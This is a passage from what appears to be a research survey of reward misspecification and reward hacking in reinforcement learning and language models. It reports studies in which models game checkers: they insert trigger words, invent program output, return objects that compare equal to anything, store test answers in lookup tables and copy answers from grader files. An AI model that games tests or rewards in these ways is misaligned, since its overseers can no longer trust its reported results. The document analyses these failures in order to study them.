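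Real reward models show the same decline. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), selecting from many samples lowered accuracy on the math problems in GSM8K and MATH and the exam questions in MMLU, while the proxy reward kept rising.

An experiment with coding agents matches the three-output example even more closely. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked in combination, as the specification required. On one task, a search procedure that favored high visible scores found a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later found and selected a program that passed 97% of the visible tests by looking up stored answers, but passed none of the hidden ones. If the search had stopped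 before finding that program, it would have kept the partly working compiler.

### Nine proxy rewards and four kinds of strength

Selection can only choose among outputs that the policy already produces, but training can also create behavior that a weaker learner could not reach. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of this. It used nine proxy rewards across simulations of road traffic, COVID policy and insulin treatment, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a related quantity instead of the intended one, and one monitored only part of the road.

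Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on every proxy, and the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. They also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, each in one environment. In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of these, the drop was sudden and came with a visible change in behavior, which they call a phase transition.

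One transition occurred where cars from a ramp join a highway. The designer wants a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks let the controlled car merge, which slows the traffic a little, while larger networks stop it on the ramp. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges and all ten travel at 25 meters per second, the average speed is 25. If it stops and the others travel at 30, the average is 9 × 30/10 = 27, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination. The proxy gives this outcome a higher reward at any network size, so the transition reflects a change in the learner's ability to find it.

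In the insulin case, the change was gradual. The proxy rewarded a low health risk, while the true reward penalized the patient's total expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

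In the other four cases, larger networks did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and survived longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, and although larger networks did no harm with it, training for more steps first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

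Two of the additional tests are weaker evidence. Finer control in the traffic simulation and more frequent infection testing in the COVID simulation both lowered the true reward, but neither clearly raised the proxy reward. They changed how the agent earned proxy reward without making the agent much better at earning it, so they don't show the effect of stronger optimization as defined here. The researchers also designed all nine proxies to be wrong in known ways, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

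Pan and colleagues also checked whether a simple measure of fidelity, the correlation between proxy and true rewards, would have revealed reward hacking. They computed it over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once at the point with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policies but still positive in most cases of reward hacking. It was negative only for the speed proxy on the merging highway.

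### Errors that a language model can learn to trigger

Language models are often trained with a program that checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added specific errors to such a checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so they could also always compute the true reward. The table gives the percentage of new problems answered correctly after training.

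| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of wrong answers pass, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Half of correct answers fail, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the right one pass | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any answer containing "python" passes | 0.6 | 2.0 |

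Random errors did fairly little damage. If half of all wrong answers pass, a wrong answer earns 0.5 on average and a correct one earns 1, so correct answers keep an advantage, and the model can't make the errors more frequent. But the damage depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reviews experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

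The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model that learned to write "Certainly" put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic. Once nearly every answer contained the word and received a reward of 1, no answer had an advantage, and learning stopped. When a model learned to write "python" instead, it produced Python code, which it could not run, and then made up the output. Training therefore reinforced a method that almost always gave wrong answers.

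Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, to find out which triggers do harm. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and its conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it were according to the true reward. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. "Reason step by" and "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, but the first started out in 12.8% of answers and the second in 5.9%. The model trained with "Reason step by" ended with a true reward of 0.02 because it repeated the prompt instead of solving the problem. The model trained with "Let me verify" stopped using the phrase and ended at 0.89, close to its result with a correct checker.

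The initial policy can even reverse which error does more harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned about as well as it did with a correct checker. However, the "Certainly" error held it at a much lower plateau than the base models. A designer who tested both checkers only on this model would therefore prefer the one with the "python" error, even though that error ruined the other two models.

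The number of errors in the reward did not reliably predict the damage. Accepting nearly correct answers only above or only below the true value halves the range of wrong answers that pass, but gave worse results than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo3-7B. This is probably because the one-sided reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. The broad pattern of delay, plateau and collapse stayed the same with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

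An exploit also has to earn more reward than honest answers. When the trigger "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models did not exploit it, probably because their arithmetic improved until honest answers passed more than half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that cannot be right, because conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, not on how often the trigger earns a false pass. At 80%, Qwen3-1.7B-Base began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

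### Errors that arise by accident

Deliberate triggers are easy to study, but they may be easier to exploit than the errors in real checkers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used the errors already in MBPP, a widely used collection of short programming tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on about 105 tests per task. Both groups had the same tasks, random seeds and computing budget, and Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

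The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. About 48% of the false passes Zhang checked were real bugs, and the rest came from problems with the longer test suite or were unclear. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. False passes were as frequent in the first training steps as later, and doubling the length of training did not increase them.

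These models could earn undeserved reward but did not learn to do so more often. One reason may be that each faulty test rewarded a specific wrong program on one task. Writing "python" earns reward on every problem, but a bug that passes the test for one task is of no use in the next. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones.

Whether a model finds an exploit also depends on the training budget, on chance and on earlier training. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, researchers gave language-model judges eight biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, taking between 68 and 478 training steps, so a run of 50 steps would have made all eight look harmless. In another study, ten runs differed only in their random seeds, and five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted. In a third, researchers first trained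 six models to imitate solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, began to hack within 100 steps of RL, and their true reward collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all after the same preparation. The evidence comes from a narrow range of learners, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### Larger models and reasoning models

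In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on competitive programming problems with incomplete tests. A program could defeat these tests in three ways, such as by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. They classified a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete tests but fewer than 10% of the complete ones.

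The true score of a 14-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its proxy score climbed to 0.86. With the same reward and training budget, the final hack rate was 0.08 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The paper describes this as a threshold, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise.

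They also measured what they call PRIME, a model's ability to tell whether a solution is correct, predict whether the tests will accept it, and explain how the two could differ. This ability appeared before frequent hacking did. It was low in the smallest model and high in the other two, which suggests that the smallest model hacked little because it never worked out how. But models that understood exploits better did not always use them more. Among the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest PRIME score but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

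In one experiment, a model's training history affected how quickly it learned to exploit a flawed reward. The researchers took a model that hacked 40% of the time and trained it on the true reward for 80 steps, which cut its hack rate to 3%. When they put it back on the flawed tests, it reached a sustained hack rate of 25% in 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164. A designer who looked only at the retrained model's 3% hack rate would not have known how quickly it would return to hacking under the flawed reward.

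*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 finished models on office-like computing tasks that offered shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from the same pretrained model, but V3 was then trained mainly to imitate good answers, while R1-Zero was trained directly with RL. V3 used a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%).

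The comparison supports the view that RL makes models more likely to exploit rewards, but the two models' later training differed in more than the use of RL. Neither model trained on the benchmark's reward, so the comparison measures a tendency they brought to new tasks. General ability does not explain the differences between models. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%, but o3 used shortcuts in 11.8% of cases and Opus in none.

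*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) offers indirect evidence about the effect of model size. It took models that already engaged in reward hacking and trained them to give more consistent answers. Among models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, reward hacking decreased in 58% of runs. Among models with 70 billion, it decreased in none and increased by 23% on average. This suggests that reward hacking is more stable in larger models, but not that they are more likely to acquire it.

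### Stronger models that exploit less

*SpecBench* found the opposite relation. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking by the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. Almost all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by MMLU, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap.

A large gap can mean that an agent exploited the tests or that it could not write a program that worked as a whole. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records could not use columns from two joined tables. At least part of the gap's decline in stronger models therefore reflects greater skill rather than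 less reward hacking.

The same study provides no evidence that more optimization is safe, since further search steps did not reliably close the gap and the worst gaps often grew. Larger tasks also had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although program length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

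Yao and colleagues also found less hacking at larger sizes in models that answered questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones, but the reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favored refusing. After training, a much larger model judged 42.6% of outputs to be reward hacking for a model with 2 billion parameters, 33.2% with 4 billion, 19.1% with 8 billion and 18.3% with 32 billion.

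The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was less prone to the behavior that the judge classed as hacking, but the flawed reward still made most of its answers worse. The judge rated 54.9% of its outputs as worse than those it had given before RL. With a reward that also compared the answer with a reference, this share was 26.4%, and the average quality went up.

### Pressure, reach and skill

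These studies appear to disagree about whether capable models exploit rewards more. Part of the disagreement comes from treating capability as a single quantity. The policy gradient's push on an output, its probability times its advantage, separates three parts of it. If the policy's average reward is V, the push on an exploit that always earns 1 is

π(exploit) × (1 − V)

The model's reach is π(exploit), the probability that it tries the exploit. Skill at the real task raises V, and a model that already earns most of the reward without exploits has little to gain from one. Pressure is how long and how strongly training applies the push. Suppose two models each try an exploit once in a thousand answers, and without it one earns the reward 20% of the time and the other 90%. The push toward the exploit is about 0.0008 for the weaker model and 0.0001 for the stronger one.

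Skill protects a model from learning an exploit only if honest work can earn as much reward as the exploit. If a correct answer also earns 1, its push is π(correct) × (1 − V), so on a single problem the more likely of the two becomes even more likely relative to the other. But on the highway, stopping the car produces a higher average speed than merging does, so a learner that was better at merging would still score higher on the proxy by stopping.

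The distinction explains several of the results. In *SpecBench*, a correct program can pass every visible test, so a more skilled agent needs shortcuts less. Thaman made the tasks harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, which lowered the agents' skill relative to the tasks. Honest solutions then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models used shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0 to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the increase for Opus is too small to be reliable by itself. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that, for most of the five models it tested, reward hacking became more common as games got harder.

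In the programming experiment of Beigi and colleagues, larger models were better at finding the exploits. The 14-billion-parameter model's true score never exceeded 0.49, so an exploit that worked on nearly every problem offered about twice as much reward as honest work. If this explanation is right, a model that could solve almost all the problems honestly should hack less than the 14-billion-parameter model. Hacking would then rise with size as models learn to find the exploit, then fall as they become able to solve the problems without it. The experiment did not include a model strong enough to test this.

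The "python" trigger won even though the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, when about 20% of answers were correct. The simple equation does not fully explain this, because it treats each problem separately and so predicts that a rare exploit will lose to a more common correct answer. The trigger works on every problem, so what the model learns on one carries over to all of them, while each sum still needs its own calculation. Group size may also matter, because in a group with no correct answer, only an answer with the trigger is rewarded. Egashira and colleagues sampled four answers to each problem, so with 20% of answers correct, about 0.8⁴ = 41% of groups would contain no correct answer if every problem were equally hard.

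Greater skill at answering explains the results of Yao and colleagues less well. Their reward favored refusing, so that skill should not have protected the larger models, yet those models hacked less. The larger models may have been less inclined to refuse from the start, or the same amount of training may have changed them less. Comparing models of different sizes at equal proxy reward, as well as after equal training, would help separate these explanations.

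## Whether "misspecified" has a meaning without a named learner

The same reward can train one learner well, teach another nothing, and lead a third to exploit its errors. This suggests an argument that nobody can call a reward misspecified without saying which learner they mean:

1. A reward is misspecified if and only if training on it produces behavior that the designer rejects.
2. Which behavior training produces depends on the learner.
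3. So there is no fact about whether a reward is misspecified until someone names a learner.

The evidence for step 2 is strong, because a change of algorithm, initial policy or optimizer strength can reverse a behavioral verdict. The open questions are whether step 1 is the right definition and whether step 3 follows from it.

Step 1 also needs a threshold for acceptable performance. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that suboptimal performance need not be harmful. They call performance detrimental if it falls below the baseline value, which is what the designer would get without deploying the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they also define an orthogonal value, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. This is typically far worse than the baseline,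 and the closer performance comes to it, the more catastrophic the outcome. Suppose the best possible score is 20, the baseline is 10 and the orthogonal value is −90. An agent that scores 15 is suboptimal but useful, one that scores 8 is slightly harmful, and one that scores −40 is halfway between the baseline and the orthogonal value.

If "rejects" in step 1 means "finds worse than the best possible", a learner that learns nothing is enough to make a reward misspecified. If "rejects" means "finds harmful", that learner usually gives no reason to fault the reward.

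### Definitions that leave the learner out

Step 1 is an odd definition because it can make the designer's own objective a misspecification of itself. It does so for Sorg's planner with the wrong model, which hardly ever ate when it trained on that objective.

Many researchers avoid this result by using "misspecified" for a fault in the reward, whatever happens in training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking. They treat the search pressure of training as a separate force that pushes the policy toward outputs where the reward is wrong. Under this definition, a reward that ranks a bad answer above a good one is misspecified even if no model ever writes the bad answer.

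Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* sets a stricter standard. A perfectly aligned reward must rank probability distributions over outcomes, not just single outcomes, as the person with a stake in them does. The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 1 and 10, and a proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10. The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly. But an even chance of the worst and the best is truly worth 5, which is more than the middle outcome, and the proxy ranks it below the middle outcome because it scores the gamble 5 and the middle outcome 9.

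This standard can reveal a fault before anyone trains an agent. In a simplified driving example, Knox gives a car +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for then crashing. That drive has a return of 3, while staying parked has a return of 0. Knox and colleagues made the same comparison using nine published rewards for self-driving cars and found that seven ranked a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked.

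The optimum test also leaves out the learner, but its result can differ from that of a ranking test. Suppose an agent should reach a goal on an open grid as fast as possible, and the reward is 0 for each move toward the goal and −1 for any other move. Every optimal policy goes straight to the goal, so this reward passes the optimum test. Knox still calls it misaligned because the return depends on the number of wrong moves instead of the time taken. Bumping into the edge of the grid three times delays the agent by three steps and lowers the return by 3. Moving away from the goal twice delays it by four steps, two out and two back, but lowers the return by only 2, so the slower trip gets the higher return.

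In AI safety, a version of the optimum test is called outer alignment. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) quotes Evan Hubinger's definition of the problem as finding a reward such that a model that optimizes for it would be desirable. Hubinger has also stated the condition at the optimum, which is that every model that performs optimally on the reward must at least be trying to do what people want. He accepted that a reward can count as aligned for a particular training method if that method produces good models with it, but he used the condition at the optimum to try to say what "aligned" could mean for a reward in isolation.

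Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, blame the task specification rather than the algorithm. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. They add that a very good algorithm might find an exploit that a poorer one would miss. Krakovna and colleagues can accept step 2 while rejecting step 1, because the specification is wrong whichever algorithm is trained on it and only the consequences differ.

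Their "task specification" also includes the training environment, however. In one of their examples, a simulated robot exploited a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The same reward might have worked in a simulator without the bug. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that designers have some choice about where to place such a fault. If a faulty model of the environment reverses the ranking of two policies, designers can always write a second reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the true environment. They cannot always translate a faulty reward into a faulty model.

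### Optimal policies that no learner reaches, and ties

The usual reply to the optimum test is that real learners rarely find an exact optimum. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) do not assume that learners will find one, because training often settles on a worse policy. They also allow for sudden improvements, citing agents in the HalfCheetah running task that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that they broke the simulator.

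This reply limits what the optimum test can predict but does not refute it as a definition. A reward can have a bad optimum that no learner has reached, just as a contract can contain a loophole that nobody has used.

Ties between optimal policies are a more serious problem. Suppose a reward gives 1 for either of two answers to a prompt, one correct and one worthless, and 0 for any other answer. A policy that always gives the correct answer is optimal, but so is one that always gives the worthless one. This reward fails Hubinger's condition because some optimal policies are bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues average over the optimal policies, which would give the reward an intermediate score.

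In practice, the learner decides between the tied answers. Policy gradient training moves each answer's logit by its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model starts by giving the correct answer with probability 0.1 and the worthless one with probability 0.01, and spreads the rest so thinly that the other logits hardly move. Let a and b be the weights of the correct and worthless answers before the softmax function divides by the total, scaled to start at 0.1 and 0.01. The equations then give

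1/b − 1/a = constant = 1/0.01 − 1/0.1 = 90

As training continues, a grows without limit, but b can only rise to 1/90, or about 0.011, and the model ends up giving the correct answer almost every time. A model that starts with the two probabilities swapped ends up giving the worthless answer almost every time. One cannot predict either result by applying the optimum test to the reward alone.

Models can also tie when they differ only in something the reward doesn't measure. One model might answer every question perfectly, while another gives the same answers and also tampers with the computer it runs on. A reward that depends only on the answers gives both the same score. If the test requires every optimal model to be good, all such rewards fail unless the designer first limits the class of models. The optimum test therefore requires a set of candidate policies, even though it doesn't require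 a learner.

### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects to judging a reward by what would maximize it. The essay concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO, in which a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action and is not an instruction to pursue reward. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a can may come to pursue putting trash away. It may also learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, rewarding the agent for reaching it also trains the agent to reach red objects.

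Turner concludes that designers should ask what each reward will do to the agent instead of looking for objectives that are safe to maximize. Turner's essay on inner and outer alignment compares a training signal to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue it carves.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the first essay that gradient descent favors policies that earn more reward. He argued that an agent that understands the world well will tend to earn more by choosing actions for their expected reward than by just trying to complete the task. Steve Byrnes suggested that if reward and task completion coincide in an agent's early experience, the agent may come to want task completion rather than reward. Christiano considered this plausible only if the reward matches task completion perfectly in practice.

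This dispute is about what goals trained agents acquire. The answer does not affect the optimum test, because a policy's return depends only on its behavior. Turner's objection applies more directly to definitions like Hubinger's, which refer to what a model optimizes for or tries to do.

Turner's other claim does support step 1. If a reward's only function is to update a policy, nobody can judge the reward without knowing which policy it will update and how. But designers also use rewards to record which outcomes they consider better. Knox treated the driving rewards this way and found real faults in them. Abel and colleagues gave rewards both functions, defining the task and helping an agent learn it, and a reward can do either one well and the other badly.

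### Hackability relative to a set of policies

Skalse and colleagues define a fault in terms of a set of policies, without mentioning a learner or an optimum. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under two rewards in the same environment. The rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If Π contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, meaning no switch between policies in Π can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. A constant reward is trivially unhackable with any other reward. Two rewards that rank all policies in Π the same way are equivalent on Π, and therefore also unhackable. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

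The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable relative to the eight possible sets of rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

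The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Compare these two policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

The proxy reward ranks the first policy higher, but the second is better under the true reward. Neither reward has changed, so the different result comes entirely from the larger set of policies.

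The same thing happens in almost every case because a policy's return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

F(s, a), the policy's visit count, is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. In the space of visit counts, each reward has one direction in which the return rises fastest. If two non-trivial rewards have different directions, some small change in the policy raises one return and lowers the other. In the table, switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5.

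Such a change matters only if both policies are in the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens if the set contains an open set, meaning that some policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On any such set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so almost every proxy is hackable relative to it.

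The same problem arises if we consider only good policies. For any ε > 0, the policies whose return is within ε of the best possible also contain an open set. So do the policies that choose one action in each state with probability at least δ, for any δ < 1. On all these sets, a non-trivial proxy is hackable if its ranking of the policies differs at all from the true reward's. Hackability then amounts to a failure to preserve the designer's ranking, much as in Knox's definition.

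Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, every reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This excludes sets of only two policies, which a non-trivial proxy can only rank correctly or in reverse. Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, so the designer's own proxy may still be hackable.

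A hackable proxy may also be harmless in practice. The definition requires only that two suitable policies exist, whether or not training would ever lead from one to the other, although Wang and colleagues summarize it as a case where optimizing the proxy lowers true performance. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return can make a pair of reward functions hackable. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They consider their definition arguably too strict and suggest versions that would ignore small disagreements or account for how likely training is to find each policy.

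### Whether a learner determines the set

Hackability requires a set of policies. This could be the set of policies a learner can produce, but that set can be defined in several ways, which give different results.

One option is to include every policy that the learner's table or network can represent. If a table stores a separate logit for each action in each state, it can represent any policy that gives every action nonzero probability. This set contains an open set, so almost every proxy is hackable. A large network shares its parameters across states and may represent only a set of policies with no open subset, in which case the theorem about open sets does not apply. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite sets of this kind, one that allows a non-trivial unhackable pair and one that doesn't.

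Another option is to include only the policies that training passes through. These policies depend on the reward as well as the learner, so changing the proxy also changes the set. A designer comparing two proxies this way would test each on a different set of policies.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. This guarantees that the proxy does not rank those two in the wrong order, but it doesn't cover any other policy that training might produce.

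Best-of-n selection is a clearer case because n alone determines the policy once the initial policy and the proxy are fixed. In the example with ordinary, good and exploiting outputs, both the proxy and the true reward rose until n = 13, and then the true reward began to fall. The two rewards are therefore unhackable relative to the 13 policies from n = 1 to n = 13, but become hackable when the policy for n = 14 is added.

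A learner determines both the set of policies and how likely each one is. The example also shows that hackability ignores these likelihoods. Selecting from 13 outputs is safe only because the initial policy so rarely produces an exploiting one. If the set had included a policy that always produces the exploiting output, the rewards would have been hackable, however unlikely the learner was to reach that policy.

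### A reward as evidence of what the designer meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as the definition of the task. On this view, an agent should interpret the reward in light of the setting the designer wrote it for.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, and her reward doesn't score lava sensibly. If the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through it by following the reward literally.

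Their model assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w* · φ(ξ) ] ), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃)

Here w̃ contains the weights in the reward Alice wrote, and w* contains the weights she would really want. M̃ is the training environment, ξ is a course of events in it, and φ(ξ) measures features such as the amount of grass crossed. β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards. The agent infers a probability distribution over w* from w̃.

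The training environment has no lava, so the lava feature is always 0 there, and the lava weight in w* doesn't affect the probability that Alice would write w̃. Her reward therefore provides no evidence about lava. The robot remains as uncertain about it as before and, if it is cautious, will take another route.

The term π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the designer's model of how the agent will behave when given the reward w̃, so the definition includes a learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a nearly optimal agent, and this assumption can change what someone infers from the reward about the designer's goals. Sorg's tuned reward for the planner with the wrong model put far more weight on trying actions not taken recently than on eating. Someone who assumed a nearly optimal agent would probably infer that the designer cared mostly about variety, while someone who knew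 that the agent could see a worm only when standing on it could infer that the designer wanted the agent to eat.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their work, which assumes a fallible designer, with that of Singh and colleagues, which assumes a limited agent. A real project often has both problems, and then a strange reward might be either a mistake or a sensible correction for a weak learner.

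Inverse reward design still gives only partial support to step 3. A reader may need to know the intended learner to work out what a reward was meant to achieve. But in the model, the true weights w* exist before anyone chooses a learner, so we can say that the written reward differs from them on lava without naming a learner. The learner the designer had in mind may also differ from the one that later trains on the reward.

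### An incomplete claim can still have a definite answer

Even if step 1 is right and "misspecified" refers to the behavior that results from training, step 3 goes too far if it means that the word is ill-defined. For comparison, "this dose of medicine is too high" is incomplete without a named patient, but it has a definite answer for each patient.

The same is true of the behavioral verdict. Once the environment, the designer's objective and the pass mark c are fixed, A(r, L) ≥ c is a relation between a reward r and a learner L that holds for only some pairs. Someone who says only "r is inadequate" hasn't said which learner they mean.

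The optimum test has missing terms too, such as the discount factor. On Jueng's grid, some pit rewards passed at one discount factor and failed at another. It is more reasonable to conclude that people should state the discount factor than that there is no fact about whether a reward passes. If a missing term were enough to show that there was no fact, there would also be no fact about which policies are optimal.

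*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes a similar solution to disputes about whether the reward or the training process is at fault for a failure. It recommends that designers decide in advance which responsibilities belong to each. For example, people might expect a narrow question-answering system not to kidnap anyone even if its reward doesn't forbid it, but want a general AI system's objective to rule this out. Two people who divide the responsibilities differently can disagree about whether a reward is misspecified even if they agree on everything that happened.

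### Four ways to fill in the learner

When someone calls a reward adequate without naming a learner, there are at least four things they might mean:

- **This learner.** A(r, L) ≥ c for the learner in use.
- **Most learners.** A(r, L) ≥ c for more than half of the learners drawn from some distribution. Booth and colleagues use an average over learning contexts in a similar way.
- **Every learner up to a stated strength.** No learner in the class ends up with a score below b.
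- **An ideal optimizer.** Every policy that maximizes r exactly scores at least c.

The third option needs a different pass mark. A class that includes very weak learners will contain some that learn nothing, so requiring them all to reach c would rule out almost every reward. It is more useful to require that none of them does harm. Let b be the learner's own score before training, which is easier to measure than Marklund and colleagues' baseline.

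Three cases show how these options differ. In the first, the reward is exactly the designer's objective but gives the learner nothing to learn from. An agent has to open a vault whose code is 40 binary digits. It receives 1 for the right code and 0 for any other, and wrong guesses do no harm. A learner that makes a million random guesses has a chance of about one in 1.1 million of receiving a 1.

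The second reward comes from a program that checks answers to arithmetic problems. It passes every correct answer, but it has a flaw that makes it also pass any answer containing a certain string of 20 random characters, which no model in use ever writes. The third is the coin-flip reward, which raised the math score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but made some other models worse.

| Learner | Vault reward | Checker with an unused flaw | Coin-flip reward |
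|---|---|---|---|
| This learner | fails | passes | passes with Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Most learners | fails | passes | fails |
| Every learner up to a stated strength, no harm | passes | passes if none of them can find the string | fails |
| Ideal optimizer | passes | fails | fails |

Naming only the learner in use is enough to decide whether to use this reward for this training run. But it is a poor account of misspecification, because we would have to reject the vault reward, which describes the task perfectly, and accept the coin flip, which doesn't describe any task.

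Judging a reward by whether it works for most learners gives the right result for the coin flip, but the answer then depends on the chosen distribution of learners. The vault reward fails if nearly all of them guess at random and passes if most can read the code from the vault's design. A reward that works for 90% of learners would also pass, even if it led the other 10% to do great harm.

Judging a reward by what an ideal optimizer would do with it comes closest to the ordinary use of "misspecified" in all three cases. The vault reward is right but hard to learn from, the checker has a flaw, and the coin flip specifies nothing because every policy has the same expected reward. But the result for the checker depends on the rule for ties. Always answering correctly is also optimal, so the checker would pass if one good optimal policy were enough. This test also doesn't show whether training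 will work. If a learner can only guess at random, training on the vault reward will almost certainly fail, even though the reward passes the test.

A limit on strength is more useful for deciding whether a reward is safe to use with a range of learners. In the best-of-n example this limit is exact, but it depends on what counts as harm. The limit is n = 193 if harm means that the true reward falls below its starting value, and n = 13 if harm means any drop in the true reward as n increases.

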